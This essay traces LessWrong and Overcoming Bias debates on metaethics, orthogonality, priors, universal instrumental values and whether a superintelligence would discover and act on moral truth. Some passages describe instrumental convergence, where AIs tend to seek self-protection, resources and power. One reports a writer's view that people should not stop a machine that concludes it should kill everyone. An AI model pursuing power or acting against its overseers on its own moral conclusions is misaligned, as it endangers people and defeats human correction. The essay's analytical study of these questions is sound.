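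In the thick sense, a rational agent also responds correctly to the reasons there are, including moral ones if they exist. A maximizer that understands the reasons against killing people and kills them anyway is therefore irrational, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim that moral arguments move every rational mind. But this definition makes the claim almost true by definition. Someone who believed that paperclips were the only thing worth having could define a rational agent as one that responds correctly to paperclip reasons, and prove in the same way that all rational agents make paperclips. The realist needs independent grounds for thinking that moral reasons exist and paperclip reasons don't.

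The thick sense does have some basis in ordinary judgment. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preferences are consistent, and he knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. Most people would still call him irrational. The example helps the realist, because it suggests that people ordinarily expect more of a rational agent than consistency. But it supports only a modest addition, because the man ignores his own future suffering. It is much harder to show that a machine is irrational for ignoring the suffering of others.

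The participants in 2013 also argued about the ordinary usage of "rational". One said that people who reject good arguments because the conclusions don't suit them are "not considered particularly rational", so a rational AI would be open to persuasion. An opponent accused him of using the word to mean both effective and humanlike. When he pointed out that some humans are effective, the opponent replied that some four-sided figures are squares, but squaring one side doesn't give the area of every four-sided figure.

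The opponent was right about the logic. Even if people who are good at getting what they want also tend to listen to moral arguments, that is little evidence that machines with the same ability would. But ordinary usage favors the other side, and the June reader was presumably using "rational" in its ordinary sense.

### Standards of evidence

A realist can reply that Yudkowsky relies on a thick standard too. He thinks some ways of learning from evidence are better than others, even though consistent minds could reject the better ones. In his barrel example, two reasoners see four red draws and one white. One puts the chance of another red at 5/7 and the other at 2/7, and both follow Bayes's rule.

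The difference comes entirely from their priors, the degrees of belief they held before any ball came out. Laplace's rule uses a prior that treats every proportion of red balls as equally likely. If the proportion is p, the chance of four reds followed by a white is p⁴(1 − p), which averages 1/30 over all values of p. The chance of those five results followed by another red averages 1/42. Dividing 1/42 by 1/30 gives 5/7, the probability that the sixth ball is red given the first five.

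The other reasoner, certain of six red balls and six white with none put back, should have given the same five draws a chance of 1/44. The draws therefore favor Laplace's assumption only weakly, by 44 to 30, and someone certain from the start won't change their mind at all. Even if the next balls were all red, this reasoner would keep trusting the original count until a seventh red ball appeared. Bayes's rule would then give no answer, because it would require dividing by zero.

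Yudkowsky called the second prior "perhaps, a less 'reasonable' one". He clearly didn't think Bayesian reasoning was arbitrary, but he didn't explain what made one prior more reasonable than another.

One reader asked how Yudkowsky could call Bayesian reasoning an "engine of accuracy", as he had in earlier posts, if it was only one of many possible ways to revise beliefs. The commenter who had compared Bayesian reasoning with classical logic replied that both depend on where a reasoner starts. That is correct, but it only moves the question back to the priors, and another reader asked, "So then how DO we select our priors?"

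The barrel isn't an ideal example for the realist, because the 2/7 reasoner might know more. Someone who had packed the barrel that morning would be right to ignore Laplace's rule. Chappell gave a cleaner example in *Skepticism and Wacky Priors*, an October 2008 post on his own blog. He compared two hypotheses that both say history has gone as people remember, but differ on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. All the evidence so far fits both equally well, so anyone who expects a sunrise must have thought the sunrise hypothesis more likely before seeing any evidence. A "counter-inductivist" starts with the opposite prior and takes every past sunrise as a sign that the next one won't come.

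Chappell thought the counter-inductivist was unreasonable, and asked what grounds there were for saying so. He hoped that general principles such as simplicity and coherence would favor some priors over others. Otherwise, which priors a rational agent ought to have might be a brute fact, and it would be "an awfully fortunate coincidence" if the correct ones were ours.

Robin Hanson had presented a paper to Chappell's class that bears on this coincidence. He argued that people have no basis for trusting their own priors over other people's unless they have reason to think the process that produced theirs was better at tracking the truth. Chappell disagreed. He imagined that someone tosses a coin and will scramble his brain while he sleeps if it lands heads. The coin lands tails, and he wakes up believing that 2 + 2 = 4. Chappell thought he would be entitled to be sure of this even though he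 was lucky.

The reply is persuasive about arithmetic, but it helps less when two reasoners disagree and each believes they were the one lucky enough to be right. A paperclip maximizer could also say that it was lucky to end up with the right goal.

In *Skepticism, Rationality and Default Trust* (2009), Chappell argued that every reasoner has to trust something without proof. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, was a reasoner that starts by giving every possible course of events the same probability. Such a reasoner can't learn from experience, even though its starting point seems fair. If it were told that the first two draws from a barrel were red, it would still consider red and white equally likely on the third. Even a million draws wouldn't help it predict the next one.

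Yudkowsky had made nearly the same point when he said that removing all of a mind's assumptions leaves a rock. Chappell also concluded, as Yudkowsky hadn't in June, that a belief can be justified even though nobody can defend it without begging the question. A commenter objected that Chappell had merely lowered the standard for justification. Chappell answered that he was claiming only that the skeptic hadn't shown our beliefs to be unjustified. He said he hadn't tried to prove that most of them are justified, and that someone with quite different basic beliefs could repeat his whole argument.

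One of Chappell's commenters argued that, on this view, a believer may start from faith in God and need only answer the arguments against it. Chappell replied that some default beliefs are easier to defeat than others, and that a preference for simpler theories defeats belief in God. A later critic under Yudkowsky's post asked how Yudkowsky could think himself better off than someone who believes entirely on faith, if both start from assumptions.

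Philosophers still disagree about priors. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, called the choice of priors one of the main problems for Bayesianism and proposed a solution based on reliabilism, the view that a belief's justification depends on how reliably the process behind it produces true beliefs. Wolfgang Schwarz has argued that any sane Bayesian view must put substantial limits on priors. It must treat situations in which good scientific methods mislead people as improbable from the outset, because evidence alone never rules them out.

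The comparison with evidence does help the realist. If a consistent mind can be mistaken in rejecting induction, then the fact that a consistent mind can reject morality doesn't settle whether rejecting it is a mistake.

The two cases also differ because bad priors interfere with almost any goal a mind might have. A counter-inductivist that wants paperclips will get very few, because it will expect a machine to work if it has always failed before. The paperclip maximizer, however, loses nothing it cares about by ignoring morality. A realist can answer that doing wrong is a failure whether or not the agent minds, but this answer relies on the moral facts that the comparison was supposed to make credible.

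### The Tortoise who won't draw the conclusion

Yudkowsky came closest to answering the objection in "Created Already In Motion", published on 1 July, five days after the original post. He took his main example from Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise grants that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But he doesn't yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other, and he challenges Achilles to make him accept it.

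Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant a further premise, that if the first two statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees but still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth premise to connect the first three with the conclusion, then a fifth, and none of them brings him any closer to persuading the Tortoise.

The usual lesson is that drawing a conclusion is something a reasoner does, and adding premises can't replace it. Yudkowsky argued that a mind has to be "created already in motion", with a process that actually produces "B" when it holds "A" and "if A then B". If that process is missing, no sentence stored in the mind's memory will start it, just as no program, however persuasive, will run on a rock.

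He then applied the idea to action, using an invented word, "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that pulling toddlers off train tracks is fuzzle. If it can do logic and sees a toddler on the tracks, it will conclude that pulling this toddler off is fuzzle. It still won't act unless it also has a process that turns "X is fuzzle" into doing X.

Yudkowsky's example of a mind with the fuzzle belief meets the objection if "rational" has the thin sense of reasoning correctly. Unlike the Tortoise, this mind follows the argument correctly to its conclusion. It then does nothing, because acting on the conclusion requires a further mechanism that logic doesn't supply.

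Yudkowsky's appeal to Carroll's Tortoise doesn't meet the objection if "rational" is meant in the thick sense, and it may even help the other side. Nearly everyone who reads Carroll's dialogue thinks the Tortoise is at fault, because he has accepted the premises and ought to accept the conclusion, even though nothing Achilles can say will make him. A realist can describe the paperclip maximizer the same way, as a mind that has heard a good reason and fails to respond to it. Yudkowsky showed that no argument could correct this failure, but the June reader hadn't claimed that one could. Yudkowsky also didn't discuss what "sufficiently rational" might require.

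### Mathematics and science

In 2013 many LessWrong readers still thought the June thesis was a problem only for morality. That autumn Chris Hallquist, a contributor to the site, started a discussion about why people found Yudkowsky's metaethics posts so hard to follow. One reader told him that they mostly agreed there were no universally compelling arguments but wished there were. Hallquist pointed out that Yudkowsky had meant the claim to cover mathematics and science too. The reader was astonished and replied that of course those subjects had universally compelling arguments.

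Hallquist reread the June post and thought it had too few examples, so in November he supplied some from Yudkowsky's other writing. Some possible minds don't accept the rule that "A" and "if A then B" together imply "B". Others expect the opposite of whatever has happened before, and when asked why they keep using a method that has never worked, they cite its past failures as a reason to continue.

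Still others never learn anything. Yudkowsky had imagined a barrel filled by a monkey that picks each ball independently and chooses red a quarter of the time. A reasoner who is sure of this and sees three red balls will still put the chance that the next ball is red at one in four, since the earlier balls carry no information about it.

Hallquist admitted that such minds probably wouldn't last long. He thought it easier to imagine a mind that copes well with the world but is hopeless on one subject, such as a creationist whom no evidence could persuade that the Earth is old. It used to disturb him that such people might exist, but he came to think that their existence would have no bearing on the age of the Earth. Likewise, he thought, the existence of a mind that nobody can persuade of a moral claim has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

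This is a good correction to readers who treated the June post as a refutation of moral realism. On the day Hallquist wrote, someone had mentioned that the post had been cited to them that way. The correction also concedes most of what the June reader had said, because if the thesis doesn't undermine geology, it doesn't undermine a moral realism that holds that ethics resembles geology.

The first objection came from a commenter who thought Hallquist used "universally compelling argument" to mean one that could convince even a rock, while the people bothered by the phrase meant one that could persuade any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. The commenter thought that physics has arguments of the second kind, since every such mind would eventually accept relativity and quantum mechanics, at least as approximations, but that no argument would get a sane and intelligent paperclip maximizer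 to value life, beauty or justice. On this reading, the difference between science and morality remains. Hallquist seems to have found this somewhat persuasive, because he added a note wondering whether the orthogonality thesis was what really bothered readers.

Another reader called the restriction to sane minds a dodge. If "sane" just means accepting the usual rules of logic and evidence, then the claim that all sane minds accept arguments based on those rules is true only by definition. One could also prove that all sane minds like ice cream by defining "sane" to include liking it. Someone suggested counting any mind "effective enough in the real world to pose a threat to my values", but admitted that this would include the flu virus. A third person objected sarcastically that the flu virus can't be taught mathematics.

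One participant gave a better answer, proposing that a mind is sane if it tends to reach true conclusions from a wide variety of evidence. This definition doesn't mention any rule of logic, so people believe that sane minds follow the usual rules because they think those rules lead to true conclusions, and in principle they could be wrong. Another participant offered a practical test. A mind that doesn't want to die, knows that a drink is poisonous and concludes that it should drink it will soon die. If a functioning mind is one whose desires help it get what it desires, such minds will have to agree on a good deal of logic.

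Rational agents may not agree on everything. One commenter quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that people rarely manage to grasp a point if their salary requires them to miss it. But nobody in that exchange could think of circumstances in which a working mind could safely ignore basic logic altogether.

A realist could apply the first of these definitions to ethics and say that a morally sane mind tends to reach true moral conclusions. But to use that definition, we must already know which moral conclusions are true. The practical test doesn't require this knowledge, and the paperclip maximizer passes it easily.

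### Persuading a mind and committing it

In May 2013, a defender of Kant on LessWrong had distinguished being persuaded of the moral law from being committed to it. Kant claimed that every rational agent is committed to the moral law whether or not it accepts it, much as someone who accepts the axioms of geometry is committed to theorems they have never heard of. The defender thought that nobody of significance had ever believed in moral arguments that would persuade everyone who heard them.

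A critic asked him to explain this without the words "compelling", "committed" or "rational". The critic could understand commitment only as what a mind would believe if it reflected, had accurate information and were much more intelligent. The claim is still false on that reading, because a paperclip maximizer could meet all three conditions and not accept the moral law.

The defender then proposed that an argument is universally compelling if no mind can have reasons to reject it and also have coherent beliefs, so that anyone who rejects it believes a contradiction. This improved on his earlier attempt because it uses only the thin sense of "rational". It also doesn't depend on what any mind would actually say after hearing the argument, so a recording that shouts nonsense forever is not a counterexample.

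The critic answered that a stubborn enough mind could avoid contradiction by giving up whatever conflicted with its rejection, even the rule against contradictions if necessary. The defender replied that this rule, at least, binds everyone. If it were false, he argued, everything would be provable, including the rule itself, so it is true either way. He acknowledged that the philosopher Graham Priest, who thinks some contradictions are true, would disagree. The critic objected that a person with a severe concussion might be just as certain of gibberish, and that nobody can rule out being in that condition.

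The concussion is a reason for humility about one's own reasoning, but it doesn't affect the definition, because a person can be committed to something without being certain of it. The critic's point about morality was stronger. He argued that statements about what someone should do always involve preferences, and that coherent minds can have any preferences. He could want to make paperclips himself while wanting every other agent to make magnets, and Kant's rule offered him "neither a carrot nor a stick" to do otherwise.

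The defender replied that Kant agreed about all but one such statement. He argued that if someone has a reason that doesn't depend on their preferences, anyone else in the same situation has it too, just as two people with identical evidence have reason to believe the same things. A preference isn't a reason of this kind, so preferring magnets for others is no objection. He conceded that Kant struggled with the question of incentive for the rest of his career and might never have been satisfied with his answer.

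In his reply, he explained what a reason independent of preferences would be like, but he didn't show that one exists. By his own definition, he needed to derive a contradiction from the beliefs of an agent that rejects the moral law. He had offered such a derivation for the rule against contradictions, but not for morality.

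## The hope that a machine would discover moral truth

Roko Mijic was among the first to object in the June thread. He hoped that a mind cleverer than ours might discover what is right, though he had no argument that would bind every rational agent. He worried that the mind's builders would ruin the chance by deciding the answer beforehand.

Mijic accepted that it makes no sense to talk of an AI "created perfectly free". He wanted to teach an AI a great deal about what people consider right and wrong, then let it work out which of those views are correct, and to what extent. He reasoned that if there is a best way to live or to run a society, people are too limited to grasp more than a poor approximation of it, so a machine that could only apply their opinions would repeat their mistakes.

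Mijic also opposed building an AI that maximizes a fixed utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. He said such a machine never changes its formula, so it can't change its mind about any ethical question. This is a little too strong. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argued in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020) that a machine might have reason to rewrite its utility function to cooperate or bargain better. For instance, it might get better terms from others if it really came to care about keeping its promises. But it would make that change to serve its old goals, whereas Mijic hoped for a machine that would change its mind because it had learned something about ethics.

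### What code makes the judgment

Yudkowsky asked what code would decide which people were correct and where that code would come from, since everything in an AI happens for a reason, just as in a brain. He also wanted Mijic to do without the word "correct", a test he liked because someone who can't replace a word may not have a definite meaning in mind.

Mijic answered that the AI would obviously be running some code, but that if people already knew what the code was, the AI wouldn't be smarter than they are. Other code might have written it in response to data from the world, and earlier code might have written that code in turn. The chain would start with code a programmer typed, though no one could follow it back that far.

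Mijic was right that builders needn't understand every step. Programmers now write fairly short training programs that produce neural networks nobody can fully understand. But the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer Unknown gave as an example, could at least tell whether it was playing well, because the rules of chess define checkmate. Mijic's machine would need a similar standard, and he had described how its code might come about but not what would make its verdicts correct. He said he looked forward to Yudkowsky's explanation of the word.

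Prase tried to imagine what the code might do. The simplest program would count opinions and declare the majority correct. A better one might compare opinions, look for inconsistencies and revise its own methods as it ran. Prase thought the result would still depend on what people had put in, so others could build an equally intelligent machine that approved of murder.

A machine whose conclusions depend on its input can still make discoveries, just as an astronomer discovers moons by relying on what comes through the telescope. If someone built a machine to deny that Jupiter has moons, its predictions would fail, and people would count this as a defect in its intelligence. Prase has to assume that approving of murder causes no comparable failure, while Mijic thought it would.

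### Sums, games and thinking harder

The commenter Unknown defended Mijic by comparing ethics with arithmetic. Unknown argued that the brain has one general pattern for "correctness" and applies it both to sums and to "murder is wrong". Unknown predicted that the first AI programmers would imitate the human mind, so their machine would reason about ethics with the same code it used for facts. Anyone who gave it understanding would therefore also give it an understanding of ethics.

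Unknown compared moral judgment to arithmetic but gave six times seven as 49, and a correction to 42 followed. The slip shows a weakness in the comparison. Anyone can find the mistake by multiplying again, and nobody in the thread disputed the correction, but the commenters had no such way to settle a moral question. Even if the same faculty judges both subjects, it may not be equally reliable about both. Prase replied that the machine would also need to start from some basic ethical assumptions. Unknown agreed, and so conceded that understanding alone isn't enough.

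Another commenter, whom others addressed as ME, suggested that morals follow from game theory applied to human society, much as good aerodynamic shapes follow from Newton's mechanics. A very clever AI could therefore work out which morality humans subscribe to. ME added that this morality wouldn't apply to the AI, since the AI isn't human.

Prase doubted that game theory would yield the morality people have. Killing a woman of 60 and giving her organs to ten women young enough to have children would benefit the species, but almost everyone condemns it. Mijic made the more basic objection that players can use game theory to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, betrayal is the best move only for a prisoner who has already decided to minimize his own sentence. One who cared equally about both sentences would normally keep quiet.

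The prospect ME raised frightened another reader, who imagined an AI that learned from history which morality people had practiced, rather than professed, and then put that morality into effect.

Mijic nevertheless relied on a related idea, describing ethics as a way of organizing a system of agents so that the whole performs as well as possible. He argued that an AI that killed people at random would lose the benefit of having them around, so it would be less successful, and in his sense less intelligent, than one that didn't. A critic, apparently the one he addressed as IL, replied that "optimal" was only another word for "good", and that an AI could regard making more paperclips as optimal. Prase asked how Mijic could know what would benefit an AI, arguing that most species on Earth would benefit from human extinction.

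Mijic promised to answer on his own blog, but the question is hard for him. A new AI might need people to run its power stations, but that gives it a reason to spare them only until it can do without them. A machine that behaves well only while it benefits from doing so hasn't discovered that murder is wrong.

James Andrix's principle, that one should increase one's ability to think about morality, avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on people being useful. He argued that if an AI's decision process produces no goals, its designers should make it think harder. Doing nothing is also an action, and the machine has no more reason to choose it than any other. Better thinking about values, however, would help with almost any goal it might later adopt.

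Andrix's principle works better as advice to designers than as a prediction about machines, because an AI with no goals has no reason to prepare for goals it might have later. One later commenter imagined somebody building a superbly efficient AI without goals, which then did nothing. Andrix didn't think he had solved Friendly AI, because a machine might follow his principle by eating people and turning them into efficient brains. Mijic liked the principle and said he would use it if he had to build a Friendly AI.

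### Universal instrumental values

Andrix had recommended something partly because it was useful for almost any goal. Mijic based a theory of value, which he called "universal instrumental values", on that kind of usefulness. He explained the theory on his blog and mentioned it several times in comments on Overcoming Bias.

A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it values only as a means to something else. In Yudkowsky's example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone who wants chocolate has a reason to pocket the car keys, get into the car and drive a mile to the supermarket. If that person then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, they no longer have a reason to do any of these things.

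Some means serve so many ends that nearly every agent will want them. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had argued that advanced AIs of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve their own abilities unless their builders took steps to prevent it. He called these tendencies drives. In March 2008 he gave a talk on AI and morality to the World Transhumanist Association, which he published as *AI and the Future of Human Morality* (2009). Philosophers now use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with different goals will want the same means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that people can use this idea to predict some of what an agent will do even if they know nothing about its final goals, as long as it is minimally competent at choosing means.

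Mijic proposed that people adopt these common means as their terminal values. He thought the result would be more objective than an ordinary list of good things, such as the philosopher William Frankena's, which includes life, health, happiness and knowledge. Humans may merely happen to like the things on Frankena's list, but almost any agent, whatever it likes, has a use for creativity.

Later writers have mostly treated the same fact as a danger. The 2025 paper examines instrumental convergence as a possible reason AIs would end up with undesirable goals by default. An agent that wants resources for its own purposes will compete for them with everyone else who needs them.

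One of Mijic's readers, Carl, had raised this on his blog. He imagined one agent that wants as much pleasure as possible and another that wants as much suffering as possible. Each wants power for agents like itself, and would prefer less power overall if that served its own aim better. Mijic replied that he had been ambiguous, and had meant only that a very large set of agents, each considered in isolation, would arrive at the same idea of the right thing to do. Such agreement means little, because the agents can still be in conflict. Kant mocked it with the story of King Francis I of France, who supposedly declared that he wanted what his brother Charles V wanted, namely Milan.

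### Yudkowsky's answer in August

Yudkowsky replied at length on 22 August in "Invisible Frameworks", the last post in his series on metaethics. He first objected to the word "universal", arguing that whatever a green button does, some possible mind has a utility function that forbids pressing it. He granted that most minds would press certain buttons, such as one that supplied free energy, but said that "most" depends on how much weight each kind of mind is given. Mijic hadn't provided those weights, which is a serious gap in a theory that was supposed to be more objective than its rivals.

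Yudkowsky's practical objection was that people who pursued only such means would lose the purposes the means had served. Every intelligent agent finds it useful to travel, so on Mijic's theory people should drive around with no destination. Yudkowsky suspected that Mijic had overlooked this because he considered only means that humans find attractive. Marcello, a reader, gave the harsher example that almost any agent would seem to gain from destroying all agents with different goals. Another commenter replied that animals rarely do this to their own species because it takes too much effort. That is true, but an agent might be powerful enough to do it easily.

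Yudkowsky also complained that turning a means into an end counts its value twice. Suppose someone values a bar of chocolate at 10 points, and a drive to the shop gives a 90 percent chance of getting one. The drive is then worth 9 points, all of which come from the chocolate. If the driver gives every drive another 9 points for its own sake, two trips around the block are worth 18, and the driver will choose them over a bar of chocolate already in the kitchen.

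The best part of the post is about objectivity. Once somebody has fixed the weights and categories, "How many agents do X?" has the same answer no matter who asks, but so does "Is 91 prime?" In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, posted twelve days earlier, Yudkowsky had invented the Pebblesorters, who devote their lives to building heaps of the correct size. They can't explain what makes a heap correct, but they approve only of heaps with a prime number of pebbles. A Pebblesorter who notices that 91 is 13 times 7 has an objective reason for scattering a heap of 91. Mijic would ask why anyone should care whether a heap is prime, but it hadn't occurred to him to ask the same about whether a means is universal.

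The question "How much health is there in this region?" also has a single answer if someone defines health precisely, so having a single answer doesn't favor Mijic's values over Frankena's. Mijic's values aren't more persuasive either, since a paperclip maximizer can learn that most agents find travel useful and still see no reason to change its goals.

Yudkowsky thought Mijic was responding to a human instinct that a valid argument should persuade anyone. He didn't condemn the instinct, but he argued that if people may let it guide them, they may also let their concern for life and happiness guide them. In his view, any argument that moves someone to change their morals appeals to standards they already have. These standards are the framework in the post's title, and he thought Mijic couldn't see his own because he was using it to judge everything else.

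Some readers thought the post unnecessary. One recalled that Yudkowsky had covered the topic in a single sentence years before, when he wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that being convergent gives a subgoal no "magical powers" in any specific goal system. Marcello asked whether the topic was worth Yudkowsky's time. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to write the arguments down and be done with them.

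Mijic at first replied that Yudkowsky was using a bad definition, by which a moral theory is objectively right only if every Turing machine (roughly, every possible computer program) agrees with it. No theory could meet this definition, because anyone can write a program that answers "I disagree" to everything. Mijic thought other criteria, rooted in reality, might single out certain values as special. Another reader put the point this way: "We judge the minds by the standards, not the standards by the minds."

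That is a good reply to anyone who uses the June thesis against moral realism. It doesn't defend universal instrumental values, because Yudkowsky had already accepted that there is an objective fact about how common a goal is, and had asked why being common was a reason to want it.

After thinking it over for a long time, Mijic concluded that the criticism was largely correct, because finding universality compelling is itself a preference that someone else might reject. He now called the concept of objective morality "nonsense". He wrote that some values might still be objectively canonical, "but quite frankly, who cares?" He had already explained that he was trying to formalize the philosophy of transhumanism, and that he wouldn't put such a new idea into an AI, for which he favored extrapolated volition.

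Yudkowsky had therefore persuaded the person he was criticizing, which seldom happened in these threads. But he had refuted only the inference from "most agents want this as a means" to "this is good in itself", so a machine might still discover moral truths of another kind, if there are any.

### Strong moral realism

Toby Ord later complained that many LessWrong readers gave moral realism almost no chance of being true, and he cited the PhilPapers survey of philosophers, in which 56.3 percent accepted or leaned toward it and only 27.7 percent favored anti-realism. Mijic (2010), in *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, answered that few of those philosophers would accept the kind of realism that mattered. By "strong moral realism" he meant that, given enough computing power and an accurate picture of the world, all or almost all beings, human, alien or artificial, would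 agree on what state the universe ought to be in and would therefore help one another bring it about. He had once believed this to some degree.

The definition predicts that if two superintelligences with quite different origins met, they would find that they wanted the same thing. Mijic thought that weaker forms of realism predicted nothing that anti-realism didn't. His example was Yudkowsky, who he said had, in effect, a long list of what makes things good. He thought nobody should expect aliens to have discovered the same list, and that an alien that learned how Yudkowsky got his list wouldn't revise its own to match.

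One reader objected that strong moral realism was an empirical claim about alien life, not a philosophical one. Moral truths could indeed exist even if most intelligent beings never found them or cared about them. But someone who plans to build a machine and trust it to find morality needs at least that machine to find those truths and care about them.

Yudkowsky replied that "realism" could mean two things. He believed that moral statements answer a well-formed question and are true or false, a view he preferred to call cognitivism. He did not believe in "transcendent ineffable stuff" that compels all agents to obey, so he and Mijic no longer disagreed about what an alien or a machine would do. Yudkowsky still said that Mijic had understood maybe 75 percent of his points and missed one completely. Mijic answered that he knew Yudkowsky's list wouldn't change if humanity did, so altering every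 human to enjoy eating babies wouldn't make eating them right. He asked what else he was missing.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

The hope that a machine will find morality unaided combines three claims: that it would know what humans value, that it would know whatever moral truths there are, and that it would act on those truths. A machine could easily know what humans value without knowing any moral truths or acting on them.

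A reader of the Pebblesorter story argued that a superintelligent AI would quickly see that the Pebblesorters were talking about primes, and would know that a disputed heap of 1,957 pebbles was incorrect because 1,957 is 19 times 103. The reader wrongly concluded that people who build an AI able to communicate with them will naturally give it a similar morality. Someone answered that nobody doubted a superintelligence would know what people want: "The problem is that it might not care." Language models can now describe human moral opinions in detail, so a more capable machine very likely could too, but this ability is poor evidence that a model shares those opinions.

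A machine can discover moral truth only if there is some. *Morality is objective*, Matthew Adelstein's opening post in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. A reply, *Morality isn't objective*, begins with evolutionary debunking arguments. These usually start from the fact that natural selection favored moral feelings that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not the feelings were accurate. Any match between those feelings and an independent moral truth would then be a lucky coincidence. An AI that learned its ethics from human writing would have the same problem.

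In another post on the forum, written when GPT-4 was current, Adelstein defended the whole hope, including the claim that a machine would act on the moral truth it found. He put his credence in the orthogonality thesis near 50 percent. His main example was Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Adelstein argued that a fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would stop ignoring pain on Tuesdays. He argued that a machine vastly more intelligent than any human would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and would change its goals.

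He expected a generally intelligent machine to discover moral truth. He argued that a machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus and know that there can't be a married bachelor. If it could discover such truths, which nobody observes with instruments, he saw no reason it couldn't discover moral ones. He also saw a parallel in human evolution. Humans evolved to breed, but their general ability to reason let them question their instincts. To the objection that a machine might have a fixed desire for paperclips, he replied that developers train AIs and don't write values into them directly. He thought even a machine with such a desire would revise it after experiencing pleasure.

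A commenter answered by distinguishing two kinds of rationality, which correspond to the thin and thick senses. He was apparently Richard Chappell, who wrote the essay "Knowing What Matters" that the commenter cited as his own. He said that intelligence is roughly weighing evidence and avoiding incoherence, and that someone can do both perfectly and still be indifferent to future Tuesdays, which is crazy but not inconsistent. Chappell is a realist, but he thought nothing in this kind of realism implies that intelligent agents will converge on the moral truth.

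He compared the possible systems of belief to a spider web with many centers, each a coherent set of beliefs. Reasoning moves a thinker along the strands toward a center, but nothing marks the true one. A machine that starts in the wrong part of the web may therefore become more coherent without getting closer to the truth. Adelstein disagreed, replying that he thought reasoning could give people new insights as well as tidy up old beliefs.

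Chappell has the stronger argument here. A machine can find and correct false beliefs about calculus because they lead to contradictions or to bridges that fall down. Adelstein didn't identify a comparable way to find and correct a coherent but false morality. Saying that a superintelligence would just see the truth assumes the conclusion he needed to support. Even a superintelligence that saw the truth might have no desire to act on it. Adelstein again used the indifferent man to argue that full rationality would supply the desire, but this assumes that a highly intelligent machine must be rational in the thick sense.

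Adelstein's probabilities also contain a mistake. He gave moral realism an 85 percent chance of being true, then added a wager that if realism is false, nothing matters, so people lose nothing by acting as though it were true. He gave the wager even odds of working, so he halved the remaining 15 percent and wrote that realism had a 92.5 percent chance of being true. But the wager only gives people a reason to act as though realism were true, and it can't create moral facts for a machine to discover. On his own figures, the chance that such facts exist is still 85 percent, and the machine would then have to find them and care about them.

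He admitted that such controversial philosophical views did not justify complacency. He also accepted that a machine that found the true morality might conclude that it should kill everyone, and wrote that people shouldn't try to avoid that outcome if it did.

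## Yudkowsky's account of "right" and the requests to clarify it

Roko Mijic had hoped for a machine that could work out which moral opinions are correct, and Yudkowsky had told him that an account of that word was coming. Yudkowsky gave it on 29 July in *The Meaning of Right*. He began by asking how the human brain comes to label an act "right". He admitted that this was a question for cognitive science with no moral content of its own, but expected the answer to make it easier to ask what really is right.

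### The child on the tracks

In Yudkowsky's example, a train is heading for a child on the rails and a switch will stop it. If someone should save the child, they should flip the switch. If a string works the switch, they should pull the string, and if a button pulls the string, they should press the button. Value passes from an end to its means, as long as nothing else important happens along the way. When Yudkowsky was younger, he doubted whether human life had any value, but he never thought to doubt that value passes from ends to means. He compared a person who wants the child saved but sees no reason to press the button to Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, who accepts the premises but won't draw the conclusion.

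The value of pressing the button has to come from somewhere. The button matters because of the string, the string because of the switch, and the switch because it saves the child, but someone can still ask why the child should live. People sometimes answer that the child may grow up to be a trading partner or a great scientist, but this raises the question of why trade or science matters. Ending the questions too early is also risky, because a thief can argue that people should give him their wallets since he should have their money. A general rule, such as that it is better for any child to live than to die, doesn't end the questions either, since someone can ask where the rule came from.

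Yudkowsky argued that nobody approaches moral questions knowing nothing. A person who knew nothing about morality would have no more reason to reject whatever seems unjustified than to do whatever Emperor Ming says. Anyone who finds obedience to Emperor Ming absurd is already using some standard. This is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's earlier skepticism, but an error theorist can accept it, because having a standard doesn't make the judgments based on it true.

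He then described a planning program with a very simple built-in standard. Its only job is to save children. It searches forward from the actions open to it and marks every situation it could reach. It also searches backward from situations in which the child lives, and labels everything that leads to one of them "leads-to-child-living". Where the two searches meet, the program has a plan, which it carries out. This label plays the same role in the program that "should" plays in a person.

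One commenter thought it obvious in retrospect that brains would search from both ends, because it saves so much effort. If a plan takes six steps and there are ten options at each, searching only forward could mean considering a million sequences. If there are also about ten ways of arriving at each situation, searching three steps from each end covers about two thousand sequences in total.

Whether an action such as jumping in the air deserves the mark depends partly on empirical facts and partly on logic. If jumping would set off an alarm and stop the train, it is a logical truth that a procedure for tracing back from the child's survival will mark jumping. Jumping keeps the mark even if the machine saves the child in some other way.

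Toby Ord objected to the idea that value flows backward. If the only way to press the button were to shoot someone so that the body fell on it, Ord thought the whole plan would be impermissible, so nobody can know whether they should save the child until they have judged everything they would have to do first. He found it more useful to look forward along each available path and choose the best one. Yudkowsky replied that wrongness flows backward from the shooting too, and outweighs the rightness. Ord answered that philosophers add up goodness and badness, not rightness and wrongness, and asked how adding up a path's goodness in reverse order helped. The order makes no difference to the total, so Ord was right that the backward flow doesn't help to say which path is best. It may still be a good description of how a planner finds one.

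The commenter TGGP, who denied that moral obligations exist, asked whether the machine would consider the length and quality of lives when it couldn't save everyone. "Leads-to-child-living" doesn't specify this, and TGGP thought the question had no correct answer.

Yudkowsky thought the human mark was vastly more complicated. It stands for a "huge blob of a computation" that takes into account whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much more. No one can write this computation down, because it is too large and people have no more access to it than to a list of their own neurons.

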